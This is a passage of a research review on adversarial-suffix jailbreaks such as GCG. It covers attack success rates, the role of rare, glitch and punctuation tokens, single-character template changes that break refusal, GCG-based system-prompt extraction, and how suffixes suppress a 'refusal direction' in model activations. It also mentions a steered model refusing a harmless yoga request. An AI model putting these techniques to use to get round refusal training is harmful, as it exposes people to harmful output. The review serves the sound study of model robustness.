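Zou and colleagues compared how often GCG and earlier methods could find a prompt that made a model produce a particular harmful string word for word, a test that needs no judge. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B and 57% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 25% and 3% for AutoPrompt. Two other methods, which adjust the numbers that represent tokens and then convert them back into text, never succeeded. GCG and AutoPrompt tested the same number of candidates at each step, so most of the difference between them should come from GCG's ability to change any position.

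The advantage was smaller on easier tasks. The two methods did equally well on Vicuna when the program had to find one suffix for many requests and any reasonable attempt to comply counted as success.

| Task | Model | GCG | AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produce an exact string | Vicuna-7B | 88% | 25% |
| Produce an exact string | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57% | 3% |
| One suffix, tried on new requests | Vicuna-7B | 98% | 98% |
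| One suffix, tried on new requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84% | 35% |

Vicuna was so easy to attack that a weaker search was enough. It had less safety training than Llama 2, whose developers used preference optimization as well as example replies.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that this difference in training greatly affected how well GCG worked. They ran GCG up to three times on each of several open-weight models, for at most 24 hours per run. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the suffixes raised the attack success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three runs produced a suffix that got no harmful answers. GCG succeeded much sooner on models trained to refuse using only example replies, often within the first few steps.

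The researchers made one of those models themselves by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, in this case replies from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests without a suffix, it gave harmful answers only 0.2% of the time on average, almost as safe a result as Llama-2-7B-Chat's. GCG still broke it easily. It had learned the same refusals without becoming as hard to attack, so a model's refusal rate on harmful requests without a suffix is a poor guide to how well it will withstand a search.

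These results are much less favourable to GCG than the 84% that Zou and colleagues reported for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The judge, the choice of requests and the time limit all differed, which may explain some of the gap. Luck also plays a part, since Meade and colleagues found large differences between runs on the same model. The result of one search is therefore a poor predictor of the next.

Tests on later models have given mixed results. In *Beyond Suffixes* (2026), Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan ran standard GCG on five open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The success rate was 94% on Mistral-7B v0.3, 91% on Vicuna, 45% on Qwen2.5, 40% on Llama 2 and 11% on an early DeepSeek model. Newer models are not always more resistant, since Mistral's model came out in 2024, a year after Llama 2, and was far easier to attack.

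Model size may matter more. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge the replies and reported success rates of 62.6% on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion, and 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with 20 billion. A check for refusal phrases gave much higher rates for the two smaller models, 93.3% and 68.7%.

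Tan and colleagues' experiment can't establish their conclusion that larger models are harder to attack because the search has a more complicated problem to solve. The three models came from different companies and had different training, and GPT-OSS-20B also writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers also shortened the search to save computing time, which may have reduced its success most on the hardest model.

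The Qwen2.5 series offers a slightly better comparison because its models are more alike. Attacks succeeded 62.6% of the time on the model with half a billion parameters and 45% of the time on the 7-billion model, while attacks on the 14-billion and 32-billion models produced almost nothing harmful. But these figures come from three studies that used different judges and requests, and the attacks on the two largest models had to find one suffix for many requests, which is harder. The results are consistent with larger models being harder to attack, but they don't show how much difference size makes.

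A failed search is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. GCG tries a tiny fraction of the possible strings, so it can miss one that would work. On the larger Qwen models, the search did produce replies that began by agreeing, but they then changed the subject. That failure shows a weakness in the chosen target, and a different target might have produced a harmful answer.

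## Why are the strings made of rare tokens, punctuation and fragments of code?

A search that ignores readability nearly always produces a jumble, and these jumbles contain a lot of punctuation, uncommon words and pieces of code. One possible explanation is that safety training used ordinary language, so refusal is weak where the text is unusual. Another is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores readability may pick mostly rare ones whether or not they weaken refusal.

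### Which tokens appear, and which ones matter

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, examined strings made on 17 open models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. The strings were not jailbreaks. The researchers took ordinary prompts, such as a request for a web address for a book site, and used GCG to find a jumble that had the same effect as each one. They sampled several continuations that the model wrote after the original prompt, then looked for a jumble that made those continuations about equally probable:

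distance = average of [log P(continuation | original) − log P(continuation | jumble)]

A distance of zero means that the two prompts have the same effect on the model's output. The team generated up to 1,200 jumbles for each model and kept the close imitations. They also trained a small model on simple children's stories and gave it a vocabulary of 46,137 whole words, so that every token in its jumbles would be a word.

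One of the story sentences was "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Its jumble began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ended with "dancers" and a full stop. To find out which tokens mattered, Melamed and colleagues removed them one at a time and measured how far the model's output moved. Removing the full stop moved it by 16.2, "Bee" by 2.8, "dancers" by 0.7, and every other word by less than 0.7. Typically, one token had a large effect and most had very little.

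The most influential token was most often a punctuation mark, and nouns were the largest group overall. But the original prompts followed much the same pattern, so the influence of punctuation is not peculiar to odd strings. Removing the full stop from the sentence about Tom gave a distance of 14.8, twice as much as removing "Tom". Melamed and colleagues attribute this to position, since punctuation tends to come last and the final token strongly affects what the model writes next.

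The jumbles used rarer tokens than the originals on both the story model and Pythia-1.4B, the only models for which the researchers had the training text needed to check. The jumbles also used tokens more evenly than ordinary language, which repeats a few words constantly. Normalized entropy measures this evenness and equals 1 when every token appears equally often. It was 0.71 for the original story prompts and 0.90 for their jumbles, and 0.80 and 0.93 on Pythia.

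The models' internal activations differed too. A simple classifier could tell jumbles from original prompts with high accuracy, even when it used only a few of these activations. The classifier did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, which suggests that it wasn't merely detecting odd text. However, it used only the activations at the last token of each prompt, so a difference in how the prompts ended may explain part of its success.

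### Word pairs that hardly anyone writes

Common tokens can also form a rare combination. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, measured this by counting pairs. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, so if each word is one token, "peanut butter sandwich" contains two runs of length two, "peanut butter" and "butter sandwich". Suppose a collection of text contains "peanut" 1,000 times and "peanut butter" 600 times. The estimated probability of "butter" after "peanut" is then

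P(butter | peanut) = 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%

"Peanut Tuesday" may never occur at all. The researchers added one to every count so that such a pair would get a tiny probability instead of zero. Their counts came from about a trillion tokens of web pages, Reddit posts, books, scientific papers and computer code. To score a stretch of eight tokens, they combined the probabilities of its seven pairs:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

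A high score means that the pairs are rare on average. The researchers scored strings from GCG and from PRS, a method that makes random changes to a suffix within a longer prepared prompt and keeps the changes that help. They then ran both searches again, this time ruling out any stretch that scored above a fixed limit. The table shows the share of token pairs that never occurred in the collection.

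| Model | PRS | PRS with the limit | GCG | GCG with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 53.4% | 0.5% | 10.2% | 0.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 13.7% | 0.0% | 16.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 10.0% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 3.6% | 0.9% | – | – |

The 53.4% is unusual, since in the other cases the great majority of pairs had occurred somewhere in the collection. Some of the unseen pairs may also come from the prepared suffix that PRS starts with. On Vicuna, PRS used the same small set of pairs for nearly all requests, which suggests that it hardly had to search.

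Attacks can also succeed with few unseen pairs. PRS succeeded on 97% of requests to Llama 3.1-8B using few unseen pairs, compared with 82% on Llama 2-7B using many. Boreiko and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the newer model to resist gibberish, which would push a search towards more natural text.

The limit reduced the average success rate across ten models only modestly, from 89% to 82% for PRS and from 28% to 24% for GCG. The drop was larger on Llama 2-7B, from 82% to 63% for PRS and from 36% to 24% for GCG.

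But the limit was very lenient. The researchers set it at 38,276, and 99.9% of stretches of real text score lower than that. The rule reduced the median score of the PRS suffixes for Llama 2-7B from about 12 million to 36,045, so the new suffixes were still almost as strange as the rule allowed. With a stricter limit that would also reject 5% of real text, PRS struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on that model in a test with 50 requests. Rare pairs may help to overcome refusal in Llama 2-7B, or the stricter limit may have left the program with too few strings to choose from.

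### What a single character can do

A test without a search avoids this ambiguity. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* describes how an error in another experiment added a space after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model then began to answer harmful requests it normally refused.

They tried the same thing with 100 harmful requests on other open models, many of them from 2023. On the most affected models, the share of replies without a refusal phrase rose from a few percent to nearly 100%. It hardly changed on Llama 2 and Llama 3. Some punctuation marks had similar effects, although the replies were more likely to be gibberish. A space did not raise the share on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-3.5, but several other characters did.

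The character in these experiments is part of the chat template, which users of a chat website normally can't edit. The researchers present the experiments as a way to study models, not as a practical attack.

Their explanation starts with the tokenizer, which usually joins each space in English text to the word that follows, so a space seldom gets its own token. The researchers checked what followed lone space tokens in 10,000 samples of web text. With five of six tokenizers, the next token was a number at least 96% of the time. After a lone space, a model might therefore predict a number and start a numbered list. Refusals seldom begin that way, so the model might then go on to answer the request.

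Seven of the nine smallest models gave more harmful answers after the space was added. Three of these seven switched to starting most of their replies with a number, which fits the list explanation. The other four did not, so that explanation can't account for all seven.

A retraining experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of Vicuna on 1,000 general instructions, putting a space token at the front of the examples for one copy. When they added the space to the template, the ordinary copy gave harmful answers to 99% of the requests, while the copy trained with the space did so for 23%. Training on examples with the space seems to have restored much of the model's tendency to refuse. The protection did not extend to punctuation marks.

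So unfamiliar input can weaken refusal, at least in this model. But the researchers point out that many of the effective characters are very common in training text. In their account, the effect depends on the context in which a model has learned to expect those characters, which a count of how often each token occurs would not capture.

They also used GCG to search for single tokens, and most of those it found worked less well than the punctuation marks they had tried by hand. A search therefore does not reliably find the tokens with the strongest effect.

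### Tokens that training hardly used

Some tokens, which researchers call glitch tokens, appear rarely or never in the text used to train a model. This can happen because developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from a sample of text before they train the model. A username or piece of web-page code that appears often enough in that sample gets its own token. If the training text contains few examples of it, the model has little chance to learn what the token means.

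Rumbelow and Watkins came across these tokens in early 2023 while working on a way to generate prompts automatically. They had grouped the tokens of several GPT models by the row of numbers that a model looks up for each token, and were looking for the token nearest the centre of each group. The same few tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", kept turning up, although they had nothing to do with the groups. Many of them lay close to the centre of the entire vocabulary.

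When the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat "SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". They then asked an early GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens and checked the failures with ChatGPT, which left 374 problem tokens. About 241 were fragments that the models completed, such as "bsite", which became "website". The other 133 or so produced much stranger replies. Depending on the token, the GPT-3 model replied that it couldn't hear, spelled out an unrelated word or insulted the user. By mid-February OpenAI appeared to have patched ChatGPT, but the GPT-3 model still behaved oddly.

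These failures show that a model can treat a glitch token very differently from how a reader would expect, but not that such a token weakens refusal, since a request to repeat a word is not harmful.

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* counted the tokens in all its GCG strings. The researchers had expected something close to a random mixture but found the same tokens again and again. On the small Llama 2 chat model, these included brackets and other punctuation, part of one of the template's markers, and several glitch tokens, one of which was a Dutch word for media files. The researchers believe these tokens help to bypass the behaviour developers intended, and they recommend removing them from vocabularies.

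A few glitch tokens recur even though each is only one of 32,000 entries in the vocabulary, so something about them must make the search select them more often than chance would. The researchers did not report repeating the search with only these tokens removed, so it remains unclear how much the attacks depend on them.

### What code contributes

The same researchers also argue that many attacks work because developers train language models on code. A model may have learned not to swear in conversation, but if it is given a program in which one command defines a piece of text and another prints it, it may follow the program's logic without applying the rules of conversation. The researchers call this reprogramming. It resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues proposed, in which a model can read a kind of text that its safety training did not cover.

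One of their experiments tested whether code tokens matter. The model had instructions to keep its system prompt secret, and the researchers used GCG to search for a string that would make it repeat the prompt. They ran the search with different sets of permitted tokens. ASCII here means the basic letters, digits and symbols of English-language computing.

| Permitted tokens | Number of tokens | Success rate |
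|---|---|---|
| No Latin letters | 6,090 | 82% |
| No letters at all | 1,582 | 80% |
| ASCII | 25,420 | 73% |
| Chinese characters | 700 | 63% |
| ASCII without code tokens | 24,021 | 60% |
| Single characters | 94 | 15% |

Removing code tokens reduced the ASCII set by less than 6%, but the success rate fell from 73% to 60%. A set with no letters did slightly better than one about 16 times larger. Which tokens were available mattered more than how many, except perhaps in the smallest set. A search restricted to English words succeeded only 25% of the time, which also suggests that symbols are useful.

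The 13-point gap between the two ASCII sets is weak evidence, because searches on the same model can differ widely by chance. Copying hidden text also differs from answering a harmful request, and code may suit copying particularly well because programs often copy and print text. The researchers say they see no evidence that attacks need any of these strategies, and Chinese characters worked more often than not.

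Boreiko and colleagues checked which parts of their text collection each token pair came from in the successful strings they made under their limit. For most of the six models they examined, the strings drew heavily on code. But GCG strings for Llama 2-7B had a larger share of pairs from Reddit and a smaller share from code than the collection as a whole. That would be odd if code were the main weakness in safety training, because Llama 2-7B is one of the models with the most safety training. These counts are only a rough guide, though, because a pair such as a bracket and a comma can occur in a program without making the string work like one.

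### Weak refusal or a vocabulary full of rare tokens?

Rare tokens could appear in these strings without helping, because most tokens in a vocabulary are rare. If a vocabulary has 30,000 tokens and the 1,000 most common make up most of ordinary text, a program that picked tokens uniformly at random would pick one of the other 29,000 about 97% of the time. To show that rarity helps, researchers would need to compare the tokens a search chose with those it considered and rejected. Melamed and colleagues compared the chosen tokens with ordinary prompts, which would contain more common tokens whether or not rarity helps.

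Their results still count against the simplest version of the blind-spot theory. They measured rarity on two models with no safety training, using harmless prompts, and the searches produced rare tokens anyway. Rare tokens in an adversarial suffix are therefore not by themselves a sign of weak refusal.

Another explanation, from Melamed and colleagues, is that a model may have learned so little about some rare tokens that they give a stronger signal during the search. The program would then favor them for a reason unrelated to safety. This would also explain why glitch tokens recur in attacks, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

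Punctuation needs a different explanation, because tokens without letters make up only about 5% of Llama 2's vocabulary and a program choosing evenly would seldom pick them. Some of the punctuation in finished strings may be left over from the starting text, and in some runs in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, the program could use only tokens without letters. The success of that restricted set shows that an attack can work with symbols alone.

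The best evidence that unfamiliar input weakens refusal is the retraining experiment with the space, because it changed what the model had seen and involved no search. But it tested only one model and one character in the template, so it is weak evidence about a whole suffix in a user's message. A closer test would run the same search with equally large sets of common and rare tokens, on one model before and after safety training. If rare tokens helped only after safety training, weaker refusal on unfamiliar input would be the likelier explanation. If they helped equally before and after, the cause would be the search or the model's earlier training.

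## Does the apparent gibberish mean anything to the model?

Zou and colleagues found that some of the strings GCG produced made a little sense. One contained what looked like a polite request to repeat the first sentence and begin with a word of agreement. Nobody had written that request. GCG had started from arbitrary text and produced something close to a description of the goal it was optimizing for. Another string, which they also call typical, contained a few words about grammar and punctuation but no obvious instruction.

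The researchers had the impression, which they describe as anecdotal, that strings were more likely to have some readable structure when they had to work on several requests and several models. That would make sense if many models follow the same instruction, while a quirk of one model helps only with that model. They did not report whether the strings still worked without the readable parts.

Parts of a string are readable, so it may work as a damaged instruction that the model can still follow. A bolder possibility is that even the unreadable parts carry meaning for the model, like a message in code. Or the string may mean nothing, and its tokens may just make the reply the attacker wants more likely. Most of the research uses harmless text, where researchers know what a string ought to convey.

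### Questions about a scrambled stock report

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest case for hidden meaning. One of their sentences reported that the stock price of a company called GoldMine Inc. had increased by 20% last week. They turned it into a string that looks like broken computer code mixed with scraps of German. The string still contains "stock", "price", "last", "20%" and the company's name, but not "increased".

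To make such strings, they used a search similar to GCG with a different goal. The program looked for a string that two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would be likely to turn back into the original sentence:

score = sum over both models of log P(original sentence | string and a request to translate it)

The researchers then gave the finished strings to other models and asked questions about them in plain English. If a model can answer a new question about a string, the string must contain information the model can use, not just tokens that trigger one particular reply.

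They used two sets of questions. The first concerned 100 invented facts about companies and people, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. One fact was about a company launching new packaging, and the questions included what the company had launched and which company had launched it. The second set had 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems, such as one about a girl who collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with 14 arms.

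For comparison, the researchers also tested the original text and the search's starting point, which was the original text with its words shuffled and exclamation marks inserted. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Questions | Models | Original text | Shuffled words | Unreadable string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Two used in the search | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Invented facts | Five others | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
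| Arithmetic | Two used in the search | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| Arithmetic | Five others | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The five other models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, whose parameters the researchers did not have. On the arithmetic problems, these five kept about 61% of their normal score, while the two models used in the search kept about 42%. So the strings do not depend on peculiarities of those two models. A general ability to read damaged text would explain this better, and the largest open model, Llama-3-70B, also did best on the arithmetic strings, scoring 0.75.

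Models seem to gain this ability before they are trained to converse or refuse. Duan and colleagues tested versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without that training, showing them eight worked examples in ordinary language. The models solved 38% and 42% of the unreadable problems, compared with 71% and 87% when the problems were in their original text.

### Picking out words and putting them together

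The researchers propose that a model ignores the noise in a string, picks out the relevant words and works out how they fit together. To test whether the model filters out noise this way, they deleted tokens from the arithmetic strings one at a time and measured how much its final internal activations changed. Tokens that also appeared in the original problem usually had the largest effect, and most other tokens had little effect.

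The evidence that models recombine the words is weaker. Duan and colleagues compared a model's activations for an unreadable string with those for the original text, and found that the two sets of activations grew more alike as the model read the question that followed. The largest change came at words closely related to the string. But the same question followed both versions, so some of this similarity would have appeared anyway.

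They also converted activations from the middle of the model's calculation back into words. One problem was about Brandon, who sold 86 geckos. The string had the words out of order and ended with "last sold Brandon He", while the recovered words included "brandon He sold he 86". This looks like the start of a sentence, but the rest of the recovered text was a jumble. A few examples also can't show how often such reordering happens.

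The researchers scored answers about invented facts by looking for the right keyword, so a model could get the stock question right by repeating the only percentage in the string, without working out what had risen. The starfish problem is harder because the model has to know which number goes with which animal. The drop from 0.88 to 0.54 on arithmetic suggests that models often find the right words but lose the relations between them.

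The search may have caused some of that drop, because the arithmetic problems are longer and Duan and colleagues suspect that the search could not find good strings for long text. Still, the model scored twice as high on the unreadable strings as on the shuffled words, so the search must have added or restored something useful. When the researchers kept only the most influential 70% of the original tokens, Llama-3-70B scored just 0.24. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because in the example they print, the shortened starfish problem has lost the number 14 and can't be solved.

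A training experiment gives the idea some further support. Researchers replaced each of about 1,000 instructions with an unreadable version, kept the ordinary answers, and trained three models on the results. These models did about as well as models trained on readable instructions, winning 47% to 52% of head-to-head comparisons. Models trained on random tokens or on no instructions did much worse.

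On a set of standard test questions, the advantage was smaller for two of the models. Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 after training on the unreadable instructions and 0.582 after training with no instructions, so it evidently learned a good deal from the answers alone.

The claim of hidden meaning is limited mainly because the search began with the sentence's own words, and many of them survived in the strings. When the researchers removed those words from the starting text and kept the search from putting them back, the results were much worse. The strings are therefore closer to ordinary sentences mixed with noise than to a language that only models can read. Adversarial suffixes usually don't start from such a sentence.

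### Evil twins

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) introduced the method they later used to make the harmless jumbles in their study of rare tokens. They call such a jumble an evil twin. They measured how closely a twin matched its original with the same distance, on which zero is a perfect match, using 100 replies to each original prompt.

One of the originals asked the model to describe how stars form. Its twin, at a distance of 4.4, began with "Produ bundcules" and ended with "cation of stars efect". The researchers also showed GPT-4 the 100 replies and asked it to guess the prompt. GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Any reader would consider this a better match, but the guess was at a distance of 16.3.

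That result is less strange given that the distance measures whether two prompts make the same replies likely, down to the wording. A question and a command can mean almost the same thing and still lead a model to begin its answer differently. The search could correct for such differences, while GPT-4 had only the text of the replies to work from.

The search's success also depended on its starting text. Its strings beat GPT-4's guesses on 92% of the 100 prompts when it began with the guess itself, but on only about half when it began with arbitrary tokens. The end of the star twin looks like a damaged piece of GPT-4's question, so it may be left over from a search that began with GPT-4's guess. As with the scrambled stock report, the most successful strings may depend heavily on readable text.

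The twins also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues tested 100 twins, made on Vicuna from GPT-4's guesses, on a range of models and had GPT-4 rate how well each reply answered the original prompt. GPT-4 gave its top rating to 75% of the replies from Gemini Pro, 62% from GPT-4 and 36% from Claude 3 Haiku. Because the search started from readable guesses, these figures partly measure how well the models handle damaged English.

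The strange tokens in the twins also seemed to matter. The researchers replaced each of the first six tokens in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and this generally disrupted the twins more than it did ordinary prompts. If the twins worked only because of a few sensible words, most of the replacements should have made little difference.

The tokens did not need to look foreign. The researchers reran the search without about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, which left mainly pieces of English words. The new twins contained fewer strange characters and matched the originals about as well as the earlier ones had. But rewarding the program for fluent text made the match worse.

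### Which tokens matter

*Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024), a later reply, argues that evil twins are less mysterious than they seem. Its main experiments used 208 ten-token strings, each of which caused Pythia-6.9B, a model without safety training, to write a specific piece of text. One string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among fragments and punctuation, and ended with "they". The model continued with "attack the body's own tissues".

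The researchers deleted as many tokens as they could without changing the continuation. This shortened 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. Digits, punctuation, code and other non-words made up 47% of the deleted tokens but only 24% of the ones that remained. The program has to fill a fixed number of places, so it probably fills the spare ones with useless tokens. The researchers noticed that allowing more than ten tokens only added more useless ones.

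They then took the shortened strings and replaced each remaining token with 10,000 common tokens, one at a time. The results fall into a few patterns:

| Role of the token | Effect of deleting it | Effect of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Nearly always changes the continuation | Nearly always changes it a great deal |
| Keyword | Changes the continuation | Only a few substitutes work, often words with a related meaning |
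| Filler | Changes the continuation | Many unrelated substitutes work |
| Useless token | None | Not tested, since the researchers had already deleted it |

For example, "Irish" could replace the keyword "Ireland". Fillers often had substitutes such as digits, parts of words or common surnames. The string fails without the filler, but the filler's meaning hardly matters.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that most tokens in a twin matter. That experiment tried only one replacement, the unknown-word marker, while Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands. Most of their replacements also changed the output considerably, but about three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that changed nothing, which a test with a single replacement could easily miss. The two studies also used different kinds of strings and different measures of success.

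The last token usually led naturally into the continuation, as "they" leads into "attack". The researchers found that the pair formed by the last token and the first token of the continuation was about as common in the model's training text as pairs in ordinary writing, while most neighbouring pairs inside the strings never occurred there. In their 2025 study, Melamed and colleagues found that final punctuation marks were similarly influential.

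Some replacements changed the output in predictable ways. In one string that led the model to mention the largest city in Arizona, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "Arizona" to "Canada" in the output. In another, replacing "feather" with "bands" changed the output from a single bird to a single band. We would not expect this if the strings worked purely as triggers, so at least some tokens keep their ordinary meaning.

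Such examples are uncommon. Only about 3% of cases changed exactly one word of the continuation. Among these, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, while the token it replaced was closer to the new word 48% of the time. The tendency is real but much weaker than the Phoenix example suggests.

The order of the tokens also matters. When the researchers shuffled a whole string, the model's new continuation scored 0.03 for overlap with the original continuation, where 1 is a perfect match. Keeping the last token in place raised the score only to 0.06. The continuation therefore depends on more than which tokens the string contains and which one comes last. Shuffling may have this effect partly because it breaks up words that the tokenizer has split into several tokens.

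Rakotonirina and colleagues applied the same tests to ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and could delete an average of 61% of the tokens without changing what the model wrote next. What remained often read like a telegram or an unstructured list. Like the gibberish strings, the ordinary sentences contained keywords and fillers, depended heavily on their last token, and lost nearly all of their effect when shuffled. So the strings may look strange because they contain only the parts of a text that a model relies on, without the grammar that helps people read it.

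People can see some of this too. The four researchers read both the string and its continuation, then marked the tokens that looked important. These tokens had a median of two working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. However, having already seen the continuation makes a connection much easier to spot.

A model can behave similarly on a prompt and its twin without processing them in the same way throughout. Melamed and colleagues converted the activations at each layer, or processing step, into predictions for both the original prompts and their twins. In the chat models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, drifted apart in the middle and came together sharply in the last few. If a model translated a twin into its readable original and then carried on as usual, we would expect the predictions to stay close after the translation, but they matched only near the end.

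### Suffixes that set a style

Very little of this research tests actual jailbreaks. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that an adversarial suffix can encode an ordinary feature of a reply, such as its layout or style, and that this feature can dominate the model's behaviour enough to override a refusal. When they added some jailbreak suffixes to harmless requests, the replies had a recognizable character. One suffix made them repetitive, and another made them turn to basic programming.

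A feature does not have to be harmful to overcome refusal. In one experiment, a suffix that made Llama 2-7B answer harmless questions point by point also made it answer about two thirds of harmful requests. But a suffix that made the same model respond to nearly nine out of ten harmless requests with poetry had no effect on its refusals. Mistral-7B, which has weaker safety training, often gave harmful answers with either suffix. The result therefore depends on both the style and the model.

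Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that not all the suffixes produced a style they could recognize. Either those suffixes had no such feature or the researchers missed it. The repetition and programming examples came from lists of numbers fed directly into the model, which have no equivalent in typed text. The researchers report similar examples with real tokens, but their strongest evidence that a suffix dominates the reply comes from the number lists.

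A consistent style in the replies also doesn't prove that the suffix means that style. If a string happens to make a reply begin with a line of code, the model will probably continue with more code. The replies would then share a style even if the string had no meaning beyond its effect on the first line.

### Instruction, hidden meaning or pressure?

The boldest claim about hidden meaning, that models share a private vocabulary, has the weakest support and has not been shown to be true. Models can answer questions about text that people find unreadable, including strings made on other models. But the strings that best demonstrate this contain many of the original words or started from readable text. This fits the earlier finding that models can identify a word from a badly spelled definition.

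There is better evidence that the strings are partly legible. Words with related meanings can often replace the keywords, people can identify some of the important tokens, and changing one word sometimes changes the output in a sensible way. The readable request in one of the GCG strings is also consistent with this. It resembles the instructions in public jailbreaks about how to begin a reply. Controlled tests have shown that such instructions can work.

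Other tokens seem to influence the model's output without carrying meaning. A prompt can need a filler token even though dozens of unrelated tokens would work as well, and a last token can matter mainly because of what tends to follow it. A token can also do both, as in ordinary sentences, where "they" has a meaning and also makes a verb likely to come next.

Adversarial suffixes may rely less on meaning than the harmless evil-twin strings do, and more on tokens that shift the model's output without conveying anything. An evil twin replaces the whole prompt, so it has to convey the subject somehow. A suffix follows a readable request that already gives the subject, so it only has to make the model more likely to agree than refuse. It could do that with an instruction, a style, or tokens that have no meaning in context.

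A jailbreak suffix may also contain less padding. When Rakotonirina and colleagues repeated their deletion test on a model trained to follow instructions, they could shorten only 27% of the strings, compared with at least 60% for the five other models. The number of useless tokens in the harmless strings is therefore a poor guide to how many one could remove from a jailbreak suffix.

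## What happens inside the model when it reads such a string?

Researchers can read every number an open-weight model computes, change some of them and see how the reply changes. This lets them trace how a suffix makes the model more likely to agree than refuse.

### Activations and attention

A model looks up a row of numbers for each token, then updates these rows in a series of steps called layers. The numbers in a token's row after each layer are its activations. A small model has about two dozen layers and a few thousand numbers in each row. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's row into a probability for every possible next token.

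At first, a row reflects only its own token. Attention is the part of each layer that brings in information from other tokens. In "The keys to the old cabinet were", for example, the row for "were" may draw on "keys". Each layer has several attention heads, which do this separately. A head gives a weight to the current token and every earlier one, then adds up their information in proportion to the weights. The weights sum to 1, so one part of the text can gain weight only if another part loses it.

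Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so information from the whole message can reach the template markers after it, which close the user's turn and open the assistant's. An adversarial suffix sits between the request and these markers, and the model predicts the first token of its reply from the last marker.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a sign of refusal in the activations at these markers. They recorded the activations for 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, averaged each group and subtracted:

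refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

This gave one candidate for each marker in each layer. The researchers tried the candidates on other requests and kept the one that best controlled refusal with the least change to the model's other behaviour.

Suppose that a row had only two numbers. In this invented example, the average is (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones, so the difference is (3, 4). Its length is 5, and dividing by 5 gives a direction of length 1, (0.6, 0.8). The projection of an activation measures how far it extends in this direction. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. Now take a harmful request with the activation (5, 2.5), and suppose that a suffix changes this to (3, −1):

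without the suffix: 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5

with the suffix: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × (−1) = 1

On the same scale, harmful requests average 6.4 and harmless requests average 1.4. The suffix has moved the request from the harmful end to the harmless end without changing the request's own words.

A difference between two averages doesn't necessarily affect what the model does, so Arditi and colleagues tested this one by changing the activations directly. In the example, removing the direction from (5, 2.5) means subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8), which leaves (2, −1.5), whose projection onto the direction is 0. Adding the full difference to the harmless average, (1, 1), gives the harmful average, (4, 5).

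The researchers tried both removing and adding the direction in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The unaltered models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. For example, a Gemma model asked for three benefits of yoga replied that it could not provide this information because yoga can be dangerous.

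Removing the direction changed refusal without doing much other damage to the model. On the largest model in each of the five families, scores on three standard tests changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, although scores on a test of common misconceptions fell by up to 3.5 points.

But the direction does not account for all refusals. In another test, the researchers removed the direction but kept each model's default system prompt, which for Llama 2 contains explicit safety guidelines. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model then gave harmful answers to only 22.6% of requests, and the 70-billion-parameter model to only 4.4%. The method also can't show that the "refusal direction" represents refusal itself, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in being harmful and in leading to refusals. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger"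 instead.

### One suffix in one small model

The same researchers then used the direction to study an adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest model they studied. They ran each of 128 harmful requests unaltered, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They included the random suffix to check whether any extra text would have the same effect.

At the last token before the reply, the activations for the unaltered requests pointed strongly in the refusal direction. Adding a random suffix hardly changed this, but adding the adversarial suffix reduced the activation along that direction to about the level seen for harmless requests.

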